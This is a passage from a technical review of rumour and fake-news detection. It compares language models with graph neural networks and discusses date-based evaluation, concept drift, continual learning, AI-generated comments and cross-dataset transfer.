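Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Moderation Matters*, found a similar gap between GPT-3.5 and graph networks. Given a message and its replies, GPT-3.5 reached 63% accuracy on Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined and 82% on Weibo. A prompt that made it alternate between reasoning and action steps raised its accuracy to 76% and 87%. GLAN scored 90% and 95%, and the typed network by Huang and colleagues scored 91% and 94%. GPT-3.5 did best with a moderate number of replies, and its accuracy dropped sharply when there were very many.

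Zeng and colleagues describe a chronological split, but the graph detectors' scores may not come from it. Their Twitter figure for GLAN, 90.35%, is exactly the average of the 90.5% and 90.2% that Yuan and colleagues published for random splits, and their 88.3% for Bi-GCN is likewise the average of its original scores. If the team copied these numbers, only the language models were tested on later messages. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may also have had an advantage, because their training data may have included text about these old rumours.

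Results for the same method also differ between studies. *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?* (2024) introduced LeRuD, which has a language model read the comments in chronological batches. On filtered versions of the datasets, it outperformed several trained detectors by 3.2% to 7.7%. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, LeRuD scored 78% on Twitter and 84% on Weibo, below every graph detector. The filtering may account for some of the difference.

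The choice of model matters as much as the choice of prompt. Tao, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*, tested two language models with a basic prompt on the five large PHEME events. DeepSeek-V3 recognised only 16% to 42% of the rumours but 78% to 92% of the non-rumours. Qwen-Plus recognised 87% to 94% of the rumours but only 19% to 35% of the non-rumours. A moderator using DeepSeek-V3 would get a short list that misses most rumours, while one using Qwen-Plus would get a list that includes most of the non-rumours as well.

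Tao and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. The language model rates every path from the message down to a reply, and the last reply on each suspicious path is linked to an extra node that represents "rumour". A GNN then predicts whether the message should be linked to that node too. On PHEME this raised the accuracy of seven existing methods by 1.8 to 5.0 points. Averaging the language model's probability with the detector's raised it by only 0.5 to 2.0 points in the six cases they tried. This is modest evidence that the reply tree helps to organise the language model's judgements, though the random split put messages from the same events in both the training and test sets.

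Language models have a clearer advantage when labels are scarce. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025), ChatGPT, given only the first post, outperformed every previous early-detection method on PHEME by up to 33.3% when those methods were trained on few labelled examples.

### Are the benchmarks too shallow?

Designers of graph detectors can reply that the graphs in GossipCop and PolitiFact have too little structure to show whether it helps, and Karn and Jensen largely agree. They report that over 75% of nodes are one step from the root. This fits GossipCop better, where the average share per graph is 77%, than PolitiFact, where it is 61%. In a star, where every other node links directly to the root, a list of who responded contains the same information as the links. Karn and Jensen recommend measuring the shape of a dataset's graphs before using it to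 test GNNs, and they suggest richer collections such as MuMiN.

But shallow trees also occur outside these two datasets. In the two unlabelled collections that Cui and Jia gathered, 72% of replies on Weibo and 59% on Twitter respond directly to the original post. Nobody selected those threads for being rumours, so they suggest that people mostly reply this way. A detector on a real platform would face the same shallow trees. The objection weakens the benchmarks as tests of what GNNs can do in general, but it gives much less reason to think that reply structure is useful evidence about rumours.

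The deeper replies could still matter. In Twitter16, 24% of replies are at least three steps from the message, and Cui and Jia argue that long exchanges often contain heated disputes that help to expose rumours. Their detector, P2T3, reads each chain of replies in order, with a marker for depth, and uses no neighbour aggregation. It beat Bi-GCN and several later graph detectors on four datasets. Pre-training on the unlabelled threads may explain part of that gain, but it is still possible that structure is useful and that GNNs are a poor way to extract it.

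A stronger form of the objection concerns links between messages. Karn and Jensen gave each article its own graph, so no network could use the fact that the same person had shared two articles, and the rewiring test leaves user histories unchanged. GLAN uses such links but failed when Wu and Hooi kept events apart. However, one detector on three small datasets is weak evidence.

### A direct test of typed relations

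All five GNNs in the rewiring experiment are untyped, as are most of the detectors in the other comparisons, so their results apply to R-GCN only by inference. The inference is fairly safe for a single thread, where a typed network processes the same shallow tree. It is much weaker for a graph with several kinds of user–user link, because none of these experiments varied the kinds of link.

A direct test would shuffle the relation labels and keep every link in place. Researchers would randomly reassign the labels among each message's links, retrain the R-GCN from scratch, and compare its score with the original's. Retraining is essential because weights learned from the true labels would not fit the shuffled ones, so the score would fall even if a network could have learned to do equally well without the labels.

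In the worked example, shuffling the link labels removes the difference between messages A and B on average. A has five neighbours, two users with states 0.8 and 0.2 and three comments with states 1, 1 and 0. There are ten ways to label two of the five links "user" and the other three "comment". In one of them, the two "users" have states 1 and 1, which makes A identical to B and lowers its score from 0.60 to 0.45. Averaged over all ten, both messages have $h' = 0.97$, which corresponds to a score of 0.57.

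The network with shuffled relation labels has exactly as many weights as the original, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the labels better than comparing R-GCN with GCN, which also differ in size and in how they treat a node's own vector. Researchers would still need two versions of the test. The first would shuffle all the labels, but this could reduce performance only slightly even if the distinction between users and comments matters, because user and comment vectors usually look different. The second would shuffle labels only among relations that join the same kinds of node, such as posting and reposting, or following and mentioning, where only the label distinguishes one relation from another.

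MuMiN would suit an experiment that shuffles the relation labels, because it has many relations and an official split by topic. Several random shuffles, with repeated training runs, would show how much scores vary by chance. A second control would keep the labels and rewire the links within each relation, as Karn and Jensen did for untyped graphs. If the score stayed about the same after the label shuffle but fell after the rewiring, the detector would need the links but not their types. No study of rumour detectors appears to have run the label shuffle yet.

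## How detectors perform on later rumours

A platform trains its detector on old messages and uses it on new ones, a difference that random splits hide. Researchers call the underlying problem concept drift. If $x$ is everything the detector receives about a message and $y$ is the label, then

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

and either factor can change over time. $p(x)$ changes when people post about a new subject or from new accounts. $p(y\mid x)$ changes when the same post should get a different label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Variety Is the Spice of Life*, give the example of a report that Donald Trump had won a majority in the Electoral College, which was real news in 2016 and fake in 2020. If "rumour" means an unverified claim, this happens constantly. A sentence can be a rumour at noon and plain news at one o'clock because the police confirmed it in between.

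### Text classifiers on later posts

Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras measured the effect on classifiers that use only the message text. They trained logistic regression on word counts, BERT, and versions of BERT pre-trained on other text, including tweets. They split Twitter15 and PHEME purely by date. For Twitter16 and Weibo16, they sorted each class by date separately, because the classes do not overlap in time. The table gives macro-F1.

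| Classifier and split | Twitter15 | PHEME | Twitter16 | Weibo16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, random | 85.0 | 80.9 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
| Word counts, by date | 56.4 | 63.9 | 48.7 | 77.9 |
| BERT, random | 87.9 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| BERT, by date | 52.9 | 73.7 | 47.2 | 87.5 |

All these tasks have two classes, so BERT does little better than guessing on later posts from the two Twitter datasets. On PHEME, where the classes are rumour and non-rumour rather than true and false, BERT loses 11 points, compared with 35 on Twitter15.

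The PHEME test is also easier than it looks. The newest event, the Germanwings crash, is too small to fill the test set, so tweets about the Charlie Hebdo attack end up on both sides of the split. When the team held out whole events instead, BERT's macro-F1 was 70.7.

Near-copies of training posts may explain the high scores on random splits. Mu and her coauthors counted a test post as a near-copy if changing at most about 20 characters would turn it into a training post. Depending on the dataset, 14% to 30% of test posts were near-copies under random splits, compared with 2% to 7% under splits by date. BERT classified all 35 near-copies in the Twitter15 test set correctly.

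But their counts also show that near-copies explain little of the gap. Without those 35 posts, BERT was still right on 102 of 114 Twitter15 posts (89%) under the random split. Under the split by date, it was right on 85 of 148 (57%). Most of the random split's advantage must come from posts that share a story or a period with the training data but not the wording.

In Twitter16 and Weibo16, words that date a post also hint at its label, and sorting each class by date separately can make this hint misleading. If all the rumours came before all the non-rumours, the newest rumours would fall in time between the training rumours and the training non-rumours, so their vocabulary might resemble either. This may partly explain the low scores on Twitter16.

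### A graph detector trained on one period and tested on another

Replies might stay useful for detecting new rumours longer than the message itself, because people react to very different rumours in similar ways. Mu, Song and colleagues tested this with Bi-GCN, the untyped detector that reads the propagation tree. They used a chronological split, then reversed it, training on the newest posts and testing on the oldest. The table compares Bi-GCN's accuracy with that of BERT, which uses only the message.

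| Dataset and detector | Random split | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15, Bi-GCN | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| Twitter15, BERT | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Twitter16, Bi-GCN | 85.4% | 48.9% | 51.7% |
| Twitter16, BERT | 59.8% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Weibo16, Bi-GCN | 89.2% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Weibo16, BERT | 91.8% | 88.9% | 80.9% |

On Twitter15, which has four classes here, random guessing scored 24.0%. Bi-GCN does better than that on later posts, but it loses half its accuracy, and its lead over BERT shrinks from 22 points to 5. The reply tree therefore helps on later rumours, but much less than one would expect from the benchmark scores. On Weibo16, Bi-GCN trails BERT under every split.

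Bi-GCN's performance on later Twitter15 posts differed by class, with an F1 of 0.51 for non-rumours and between 0.31 and 0.39 for the three kinds of rumour. A detector that only has to separate rumours from non-rumours might do somewhat better than the four-class accuracies imply, but the experiment did not test that.

There appears to be no comparable experiment on an R-GCN that scores messages. The closest is Mehta and Goldwasser's test on news outlets, in which accuracy also fell sharply on data from a later period.

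### When the comments already contain the answer

One model in the same study scored almost as well on later Weibo16 posts (94.6%) as under the random split (95.5%). It applies attention to the text of the source message and its comments, and uses no graph. Without the source message, it still scored 93.8%.

The likely reason is that many commenters had already debunked the rumours. Mu and colleagues found that words such as "false", "really?" and "truth" were common in comments on rumours, while comments on non-rumours were more about daily life. The vocabulary of the comments is also stable over time. Training and test comments on Weibo16 shared 26.7% of their distinct words under the random split and 26.2% under the split by date, whereas the overlap for messages on Twitter15 fell from 19.6% to 11.2%. Weibo16 posts have 804 comments on average, so people have many chances to debunk them.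 A detector that relies on these comments can collect rumours the public has already identified, but it cannot give an early warning.

How Weibo16 was built may matter as much. Its non-rumours reportedly come from mainstream media, and a classifier that used only the poster's profile reached 93.6% on later Weibo16 posts. The same approach reached 37.5% on Twitter15, where the classes have no such difference in source.

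The comment-reading model's score also fell, to 79.2%, when it was trained on newer Weibo16 posts and tested on older ones. On Weibo20 the pattern reversed, with 85.0% on newer posts and 94.0% on older ones. Mu and colleagues think that models do better on older posts because they learn rumours that recur. The reversal suggests that some periods are harder than others, so a single split by date may give a misleading estimate. Mu and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, which at least reveals the variation, and leaving out of the test set any rumour that already appears in the training data.

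*Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (Monti, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) provides a better case for graph detectors. Its data are Twitter cascades (a tweet and its reposts) for 1,084 fact-checked claims that spread between May 2013 and January 2018. Its attention network is one of the few detectors with typed links that anyone has tested over time. Features on each link show whether one author follows the other and whether the story passed between them, with the direction in each case.

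With random splits, the network built by Monti and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.927. They also trained it on the oldest 80% of stories and tested it on the rest in overlapping time windows. Performance declined slightly, and only once the test stories were about 180 days newer than the training stories. When the network classified single cascades instead of whole stories, its performance fell 4% after 260 days.

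These losses are small compared with Bi-GCN's, probably in part because the models use different inputs. Bi-GCN relies on words, whereas Monti and colleagues found user profiles and spreading patterns most useful. They dropped tweet text from the single-cascade version of their model because removing it raised the AUC by 4%. They also found that users who mostly shared true stories formed a separate community from those who mostly shared false ones. Such communities may last for years, much longer than the few days that a rumour's topic lasts.

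The evidence for the headline result is limited, though. Each test window held 73 stories on average, of which only about 12 would be in the rarer class, so chance alone could move the AUC by about five points. Twitter's interface also returned current follower lists without dates, so the follow links probably include some that formed after the stories had spread.

### Links and features from the future

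Most social graphs contain future information of this kind, because researchers collect the data long after the events. Suppose that in March Ben reposts Ana's message about the bridge, and in April he reposts three hoaxes. In a graph collected in May, a two-layer R-GCN includes the hoaxes in Ben's vector and uses that vector to score the March message, although nobody could have known about the hoaxes on the day of the message.

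Other information from the future is harder to notice. A plain GCN scales each neighbour's contribution by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. If Ben had 3 links in March and 48 in May, his weight in the later graph is a quarter of what it was, although he did not interact with the message again. Follower counts also grow, and accounts created for a later event appear as nodes. Links that form after a debunking are the most misleading, because fact-checkers and people quoting them reply mostly to false claims. A detector can learn that a message linked to such accounts is a rumour, but a new message has no such links.

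In *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted the articles in PolitiFact and GossipCop by date and built separate graphs for training, tuning and testing, so that training used no articles or reposts from a later period. With this split, the F1 scores of four earlier graph detectors, including the relation-typed detector FANG, fell by up to 8.6 points.

| F1 with split by date | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
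|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 81.7 | 69.1 |
| FANG | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| GCN | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.9 | 85.5 |
| DAWN | 89.8 | 93.0 |

FANG's typed relations gave it no advantage over a plain GCN. Links between articles did help on GossipCop, where the GCN beat BERT by almost 16 points. This GCN links two articles if the same users reposted both, a type of link that Karn and Jensen's rewiring experiment did not cover. But GossipCop's real news comes from a single outlet, so the links may only help the GCN recognise that outlet. On PolitiFact, the GCN beat BERT by 1.3 points, on about 119 test articles.

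Kim and colleagues designed the detector DAWN for this setting. They noticed that people who repost an article quickly tend to share either mostly real or mostly fake news, while late reposters mix the two. Late reposts therefore create more links between real and fake articles, and neighbour aggregation then makes the vectors of those articles more alike. DAWN sorts the reposts behind each link into four groups, by whether the repost was early and whether that user usually reposts early. A small network turns the number of reposts in each group into a weight for the link, between 0 and 1. A ranking loss trains the network to give links between articles with the same label more weight than links between articles with different labels.

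The gain is clear on GossipCop, where accuracy rose by 5.6 points over the best earlier method, or about 100 more test articles classified correctly. The method looks fragile on PolitiFact, where its F1 without the ranking loss was 76.5, below the plain GCN's. It also needs a cutoff for what counts as early, which Kim and colleagues set at 30 minutes for PolitiFact and 5 minutes for GossipCop.

The split still gives each test article every repost it received until the end of the test period. An article from the start of that period therefore has a long record of reposts, so the scores do not measure how well the detector would classify an article on the day it was published.

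### Scoring a message in its first hours

A few minutes after a message is posted, a detector has only the text and the author's profile, which are the kind of evidence that becomes outdated fastest. The reply patterns that might carry over from older rumours have not formed yet. With no comments or reposts to aggregate, a relation-typed network is little more than a text classifier with profile data, and text classifiers lose most of their advantage on new stories.

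Scoring messages early also creates a mismatch with training. A detector trained on finished threads has learned weights for averages over dozens or hundreds of comments, but a single early comment can swing the average. In the worked example, one comment moved message A's score from 0.12 to 0.83. A review queue ranks messages of very different ages on the same scale, so an old message with many mildly suspicious comments may rank above a new, more dangerous one.

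Monti and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training a separate network for each cut-off, from 0 to 24 hours after the first tweet. Performance rose sharply between 0 hours and 1 hour, with the AUC above 0.90 after about 2 hours, and levelled off at about 15 hours. A platform could do the same and apply the network trained for each message's age.

A few hours were also enough in other tests. Liu and colleagues report that most messages in their data received many replies within the first hour, and that on PHEME and the Twitter collection their detector did nearly as well with only those replies as with all of them. On a dataset that mixes several sources, however, it needed as many replies as possible.

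Han, Karunasekeran and Leckie (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection*, used a GNN that received no text, only numerical data from user profiles and the pattern of tweets and retweets. The input was limited to the first 100 tweets or the first five hours, whichever was smaller. The GNN reached 81.1% accuracy on PolitiFact and 84.4% on GossipCop. Adding links for who follows whom did not help, as accuracy was then 80.5% and 84.1%. Han and colleagues point out that Twitter strictly limited access to follow data, so a detector might not get it in time.

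Han's and Monti's early-detection tests both used random splits of the stories, so they measure the performance loss from shortened threads when the detector has already trained on news from the same period. Recent studies of graph detectors often do not test shortened threads on later news either. Tao and colleagues, for example, state that they follow the standard benchmark setting and not a strictly time-based protocol for early detection. A stricter test would split the stories by date and also shorten the threads, and the combined loss could well be larger than either loss alone.

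Some researchers generate the missing comments. *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts* (2025) trains a language model to write comments for messages that have few or none, then gives them to a detector. In most settings, the generated comments led to better detection than the real ones. This is useful if it holds, but generated comments contain no observations of the event. Any information they add must come from the message or from the language model's training data, which for a model trained in 2024 may include how a rumour from 2015 turned out.

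*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) identifies two ways hindsight inflates scores. Language models can remember outcomes from their training data, and systems that search for evidence can retrieve documents written after the claim. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. The best test would use claims made after the model's training ended, but according to the paper, no dataset of such claims with dated evidence exists yet. Mu and her coauthors raised a milder version of this concern about BERT, which was trained after the rumours in all four of their datasets.

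### Retraining on newer data

The simplest remedy is to retrain often. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) describes two schedules for testing this on false claims by the former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro, ordered by date. One trains on a moving six-month window, and the other starts with six months of data and keeps adding more. The moving window discards outdated patterns, while the growing set retains more examples, including rumours that may return. Rumour datasets with a few hundred messages are too small for either schedule, which may be why researchers rarely test graph detectors this way.

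Results from Wang and colleagues give an indirect estimate of how much recent training data helps. They trained text-based detectors on GossipCop articles up to 2017, tested them on articles from 2018, and then repeated this without the newest training articles. Their best detector's macro-F1 fell from 80.0 to 79.6 without the newest 10%, 79.2 without the newest 30% and 78.7 without the newest half. Part of this loss must come from having fewer training examples, whatever their date. Recent data therefore seems to improve macro-F1 by about a point on this dataset, far less than the drops on Twitter15 would suggest. Celebrity gossip may change more slowly than breaking news.

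Their detector, MISDER, is designed to predict the drift. It adds a block of numbers to the input of a BERT classifier and learns a separate block for each period, keeping the rest of the classifier fixed. A forecasting model then extrapolates from these blocks to the next period. The best version raised BERT's macro-F1 from 78.3 to 80.0 on GossipCop and from 75.5 to 76.8 on a Weibo collection that runs from 2010 to 2018. Its accuracy on Weibo was 85.6%, compared with 79.7% for always answering "real". Forecasting can only continue a trend, so it seems unlikely to help with a sudden event.

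Pre-training a graph detector on recent unlabelled threads, as Cui and Jia did, would mean a platform did not have to wait for labels. However, Cui and Jia did not test this approach on later rumours.

### Continual learning

Retraining on all past data takes more computation as the data grows. Training an existing network only on the new data takes less, but the network tends to become less accurate on the old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Han and colleagues demonstrated this with GNNs. A network trained on PolitiFact did poorly on GossipCop, and after further training on GossipCop it did well there but poorly on PolitiFact.

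They tried two remedies from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on a sequence of tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_k^{*})^2$$

$\theta_k^{*}$ is the value of weight $k$ after the old task, $F_k$ estimates how important that weight was, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. With $\lambda = 10$, moving a weight of importance 2 by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss, while moving a weight of importance 0 adds nothing.

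Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores some old examples. It then trains on the new data without letting the loss on the stored examples rise.

The table gives the accuracy of a network trained first on PolitiFact and then on GossipCop, using elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with 300 old articles to estimate each weight's importance.

| Strength of the penalty, $\lambda$ | PolitiFact (old) | GossipCop (new) |
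|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 70.6% | 77.5% |
| 100,000 | 73.7% | 75.0% |

A stronger penalty preserves more performance on the old task but lowers performance on the new one. Even the most balanced setting is 7 to 9 points below the 81.1% and 84.4% that Han and colleagues got by training on each dataset separately. GEM generally did better than EWC, and neither added much training time. The two datasets cover overlapping years and differ mainly in subject, so the experiment shows how a network adapts to a new kind of news, not to the passage of time.

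*Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (2025) trains detectors on the text and images from one event after another. By the end of training, accuracy on the first event had fallen by about 12.6 points with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 9.5 points with replay, which mixes stored examples into later training. The drop was smaller with the paper's own method.

A moderator needs a detector that scores well on the next event, and a method could forget nothing and still fail on a new story. Remembering the first event helps if its rumours come back, as some do, or if the network learned something general from it. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) comes closer to practical use by taking news events in order of date, labelling a few posts from each and testing on the rest of that event. This suits a newsroom that can check a handful of claims within hours, but it does not cover the period before those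 labels exist.

Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025), in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, assume that no labels are available for the new topic. Their method, FNDCD, trains a two-layer untyped GCN on propagation trees. During training, it estimates how likely each thread's label is to follow from general patterns rather than peculiarities of one event, and gives less weight to threads where this seems unlikely. They trained on general rumours from Twitter and tested on COVID-19 posts from Weibo, then did the same in the opposite direction.

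FNDCD scored 75.4% on Weibo and 69.3% on Twitter, while Bi-GCN scored 56.9% and 61.6%. About 63% of the posts in both test sets are fake, so always answering "fake" would have beaten Bi-GCN on both. The change of language makes the test harder than a change of topic alone. FNDCD's improvement is substantial but depends on a setting for the share of general threads, which the team set to 0.7 in one direction and 0.6 in the other. A platform facing a new topic would have no labels to tune it with.

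### Posts and comments written by AI

The main rumour benchmarks predate the wide use of language models, so none of their date-based splits captures the spread of AI-generated text, which may be the largest recent change in the data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026.

AI-generated text is harder to measure on social networks. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found that the share of posts flagged as AI-generated on the blogging site Medium stayed near the detector's error rate until December 2022, then rose rapidly. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 40% for Medium and the question site Quora, but only 2.5% for Reddit posts up to July 2024. The Reddit figure is hard to distinguish from zero if the detector wrongly flags 1% to 2%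 of human posts, as the one in the 2024 study did. These figures are also more than two years old.

AI-written posts can make a rumour detector less accurate in several ways. A language model can rewrite a rumour in the style of a news agency, which removes a cue that text classifiers use. It can also word the same claim in many different ways, so that matching near-copies no longer works. If ordinary users also polish their writing with AI, a detector that associates smooth prose with news outlets will overrate the credibility of their posts.

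Comments matter more for graph detectors. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, tested detectors that use comments as evidence on ten datasets, including PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16. Comments generated by a language model lowered performance by up to 14.4% and made the detectors' probabilities less reliable, which matters for any queue that combines those probabilities with expected reach.

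Because the update formula uses averages, bland comments can dilute a message's score. If seven comments with state 0 joined the three under message A, the comment average would fall from 0.67 to 0.20 and the score from 0.60 to 0.22. A relation-typed network averages users separately, so the user term would stay the same unless the accounts posting the comments also reposted the message.

Filtering out AI-generated material is an unreliable defence because the filters also become less accurate over time. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on misinformation posted between 2023 and 2025. The share of AI images they caught fell by 16% to 36% between early 2023 and late 2025. Wan and colleagues tried three defences: filtering out generated comments, splitting the comments into groups and taking a majority vote, and updating the detector with corrected examples.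 Updating worked best, but it needs a steady supply of newly labelled messages, and it is hard to know when to stop updating.

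## How detectors transfer between datasets, platforms and languages

Splitting one dataset by date keeps the platform, the collection method and the meaning of the labels the same, but all three may change when a detector is tested on another dataset. Most published transfer tests train on one Twitter dataset and test on another. Very few test across platforms, and none of those found for this report uses typed relations.

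### Five detectors on unfamiliar Twitter data

Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest of these tests in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*. They took five detectors with public code, none of which uses typed relations, and kept the original settings. Two of them, Bi-GCN and TD-RvNN, use the reply tree. TD-RvNN is a recursive network that works down the tree from the source tweet. BranchLSTM reads each chain of replies in order and averages its predictions over the chains. SAVED learns to separate a thread's topic from how people write about it. BERT reads only the source tweet.

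The team trained the detectors on four classes (true, false, unverified and non-rumour) and tested them within and across datasets. Within PHEME, they held out one event at a time. The bottom row of the table, calculated from the class counts, shows the accuracy of always predicting the most common class.

| Accuracy | Within Twitter15 | Within PHEME | PHEME to Twitter15 | Twitter15 to PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
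| BranchLSTM | 59.1% | 61.0% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| TD-RvNN | 70.7% | 55.5% | 34.5% | 18.0% |
| Bi-GCN | 88.6% | 55.5% | 40.0% | 17.9% |
| SAVED | 66.7% | 46.8% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| BERT | 86.7% | 62.8% | 37.7% | 15.2% |
| One constant answer | 26% | 63% | 26% | 63% |

Bi-GCN's accuracy on Twitter15 falls from 88.6% to 40.0% when it is trained on PHEME instead of Twitter15. When it is trained on Twitter15 and tested on PHEME, its accuracy is only 17.9%, partly because the class mix differs. Non-rumours make up 26% of this version of Twitter15 and 63% of PHEME, so a detector trained on Twitter15 predicts rumours far too often. Bi-GCN classified about 1,150 of PHEME's 6,425 threads correctly. Even if all of those were non-rumours, it mistook at least 71% of the non-rumours for some kind of rumour, which would make a review queue useless.

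These datasets should have been easy to move between. Both come from Twitter in 2014–2016, and they share some topics.

Scores within PHEME predicted performance on another dataset better than scores within Twitter15 did. Bi-GCN trained on PHEME had a macro-F1 of 0.31 on held-out PHEME events and 0.38 on Twitter15, whereas Bi-GCN trained on Twitter15 fell from 0.86 on that dataset to 0.19 on PHEME. Kochkina and colleagues attribute this to PHEME's harder within-dataset test, in which every test event is new. The ranking of the detectors also changed. BranchLSTM came last within Twitter15 but first when the detectors were trained on Twitter15 and tested on PHEME, so a lead on one benchmark is weak evidence of a lead on another.

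Transfer scores can also be misleadingly low when datasets define their labels differently. Kochkina and colleagues point out that the earlier BERT experiment by Ni and colleagues matched PHEME's rumour and non-rumour labels with the true and false labels of Twitter15 and Twitter16. A classifier that learned to separate rumours from non-rumours perfectly would still do badly at separating true from false.

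### COVID-RV, a test set from 2020

The same team built COVID-RV to test the detectors on rumours from a later period. They took 62 false claims about COVID-19 that Wikipedia lists and looked for tweets about them among 424,073 English tweets from January to November 2020, each with over 100 retweets. Annotators then judged whether each candidate was relevant and whether it agreed with the claim. The final set has 775 threads, with a median of 53 tweets per thread, compared with 10 in PHEME.

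In COVID-RV, a thread counts as "false" if its annotated tweet supports the false claim (481 threads) and as "true" if the tweet disputes it (294 threads), so every "true" thread is built around a correction. In PHEME, "true" normally marks a report that journalists later confirmed. A detector trained on PHEME therefore learns to recognise accurate breaking news, which is of little help in recognising a debunking.

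Kochkina and colleagues trained the five detectors on six combinations of the older datasets. They also tested CT-BERT and CT-SAVED, two versions trained on unlabelled tweets about the pandemic, with about 19,000 extra conversations for CT-SAVED. No model beat the baseline macro-F1 of 0.285 with any of the training data. The only one to equal it was CT-BERT trained on PHEME's three rumour classes, which predicted "true" every time.

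The baseline also always answers "true", because that was the most common class in the training data. In COVID-RV, "false" is more common, and a program that always answered "false" would score about 0.38.

The comparison is unfair to the detectors, though, because they learned three or four classes and COVID-RV contains only two. Every prediction of "unverified" or "non-rumour" is therefore wrong. Judging by its precision and recall, Bi-GCN predicted one of those two classes for about 60% of the threads after training on all three datasets. CT-BERT sometimes did so for every thread and scored zero. The reported macro-F1 also appears to average over all the classes a detector can predict, including those with no examples, while the baseline's averages over two. The last column below averages over only the two classes in COVID-RV.

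| Detector and training data | F1, true | F1, false | Reported macro-F1 | Two-class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 0.57 | 0 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Bi-GCN, all three datasets | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.134 | 0.27 |
| TD-RvNN, Twitter15 and Twitter16 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.189 | 0.38 |
| SAVED, Twitter16 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.199 | 0.40 |
| CT-SAVED, Twitter15 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.215 | 0.43 |

On this basis, several detectors score above 0.285, but only two of the 42 combinations, the last two in the table, beat the 0.38 that always answering "false" would score. Bi-GCN does not reach 0.285 with any training set.

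The team also removed the mismatch directly by training SAVED, BERT and their pandemic versions on two classes. The best macro-F1 was 0.52, from SAVED trained on all three datasets, while tossing a coin would score about 0.49. The extra classes make the published scores look worse than they should, but the models still fail without them. The team did not run this two-class test on Bi-GCN.

### A few labelled threads from the new topic

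When a new topic appears, a platform can have someone label a few threads and add them to the training data. Kochkina and colleagues tested this on COVID-19 claims, adding first one labelled conversation per claim and then three. Bi-GCN's accuracy rose from 20% to 51% with one and 52% with three, but its macro-F1 rose only from 0.13 to 0.18.

Bi-GCN had mostly learned to predict "false". With three conversations per claim, it found 95% of the false threads and 1% of the true ones. The added threads were mostly false, so it learned little from their labels beyond the new dataset's class mix. The 52% accuracy is below the roughly 60% that always predicting "false" would give.

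BERT used the labels better. With three conversations per claim, it reached 60% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.50, although it still found only 16% of the true threads. The task had also become easier, because the test threads discuss the same 62 claims as the added examples. A detector can do well on such threads by memorising which claims are false, which does not help it judge new claims.

### Does vocabulary predict the drop?

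Kochkina and colleagues measured how far the words of a test set depart from those of the training set with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i} p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of word $i$ in the test set and $q_i$ is its share in the training set. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and grows when words common in the test set are rare in the training set. It was 0.11 between parts of Twitter15 and 0.49 when the training set was Twitter15 and the test set was COVID-RV.

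The correlation between this distance and the detectors' average accuracy was −0.76, but much of it comes from tests that used the same dataset for training and testing, which have both the smallest distances and the highest accuracies. Among the ten published pairs in which the training and test sets differ, the correlation is close to zero. For example, adding one labelled thread per claim raised average accuracy from 22% to 47%, while the distance fell only from 0.512 to 0.508. A platform can compute the distance without labels and use it to tell familiar data from unfamiliar data, but it is a poor guide to which unfamiliar dataset will be hardest.

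### Looking up evidence instead

The five detectors classify a claim using the wording of the tweets or the replies. A system can also search for reports about the claim, and the one in *Knowledge Graphs for Real-World Rumour Verification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues, 2024) does this without using the reply thread.

For each rumour, the system retrieves up to ten news articles published on the same day or earlier. It then scores every sentence by how many words in a row it shares with the rumour. Runs of matching words of lengths $m_1, m_2, \dots$ in a sentence of $w$ words give

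$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i}\frac{m_i(m_i+1)}{2},$$

so a 20-word sentence with matching runs of two and three words scores $(3+6)/20 = 0.45$. The formula favours long runs because a phrase such as "Sydney opera house" identifies an event better than three scattered words do. The system turns the best sentences into a graph of who did what to whom, follows paths of up to three links between the things the rumour mentions, and gives the resulting text to a language model along with the tweet. This is also a typed graph, but its nodes are people, places and things in the news, and its links are verbs.

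After training on PHEME's three rumour classes, this system reached a two-class macro-F1 of 0.53 on COVID-RV. With the same training data, SAVED reached 0.35 and Bi-GCN 0.21. All three could also predict "unverified", which again counted as an error.

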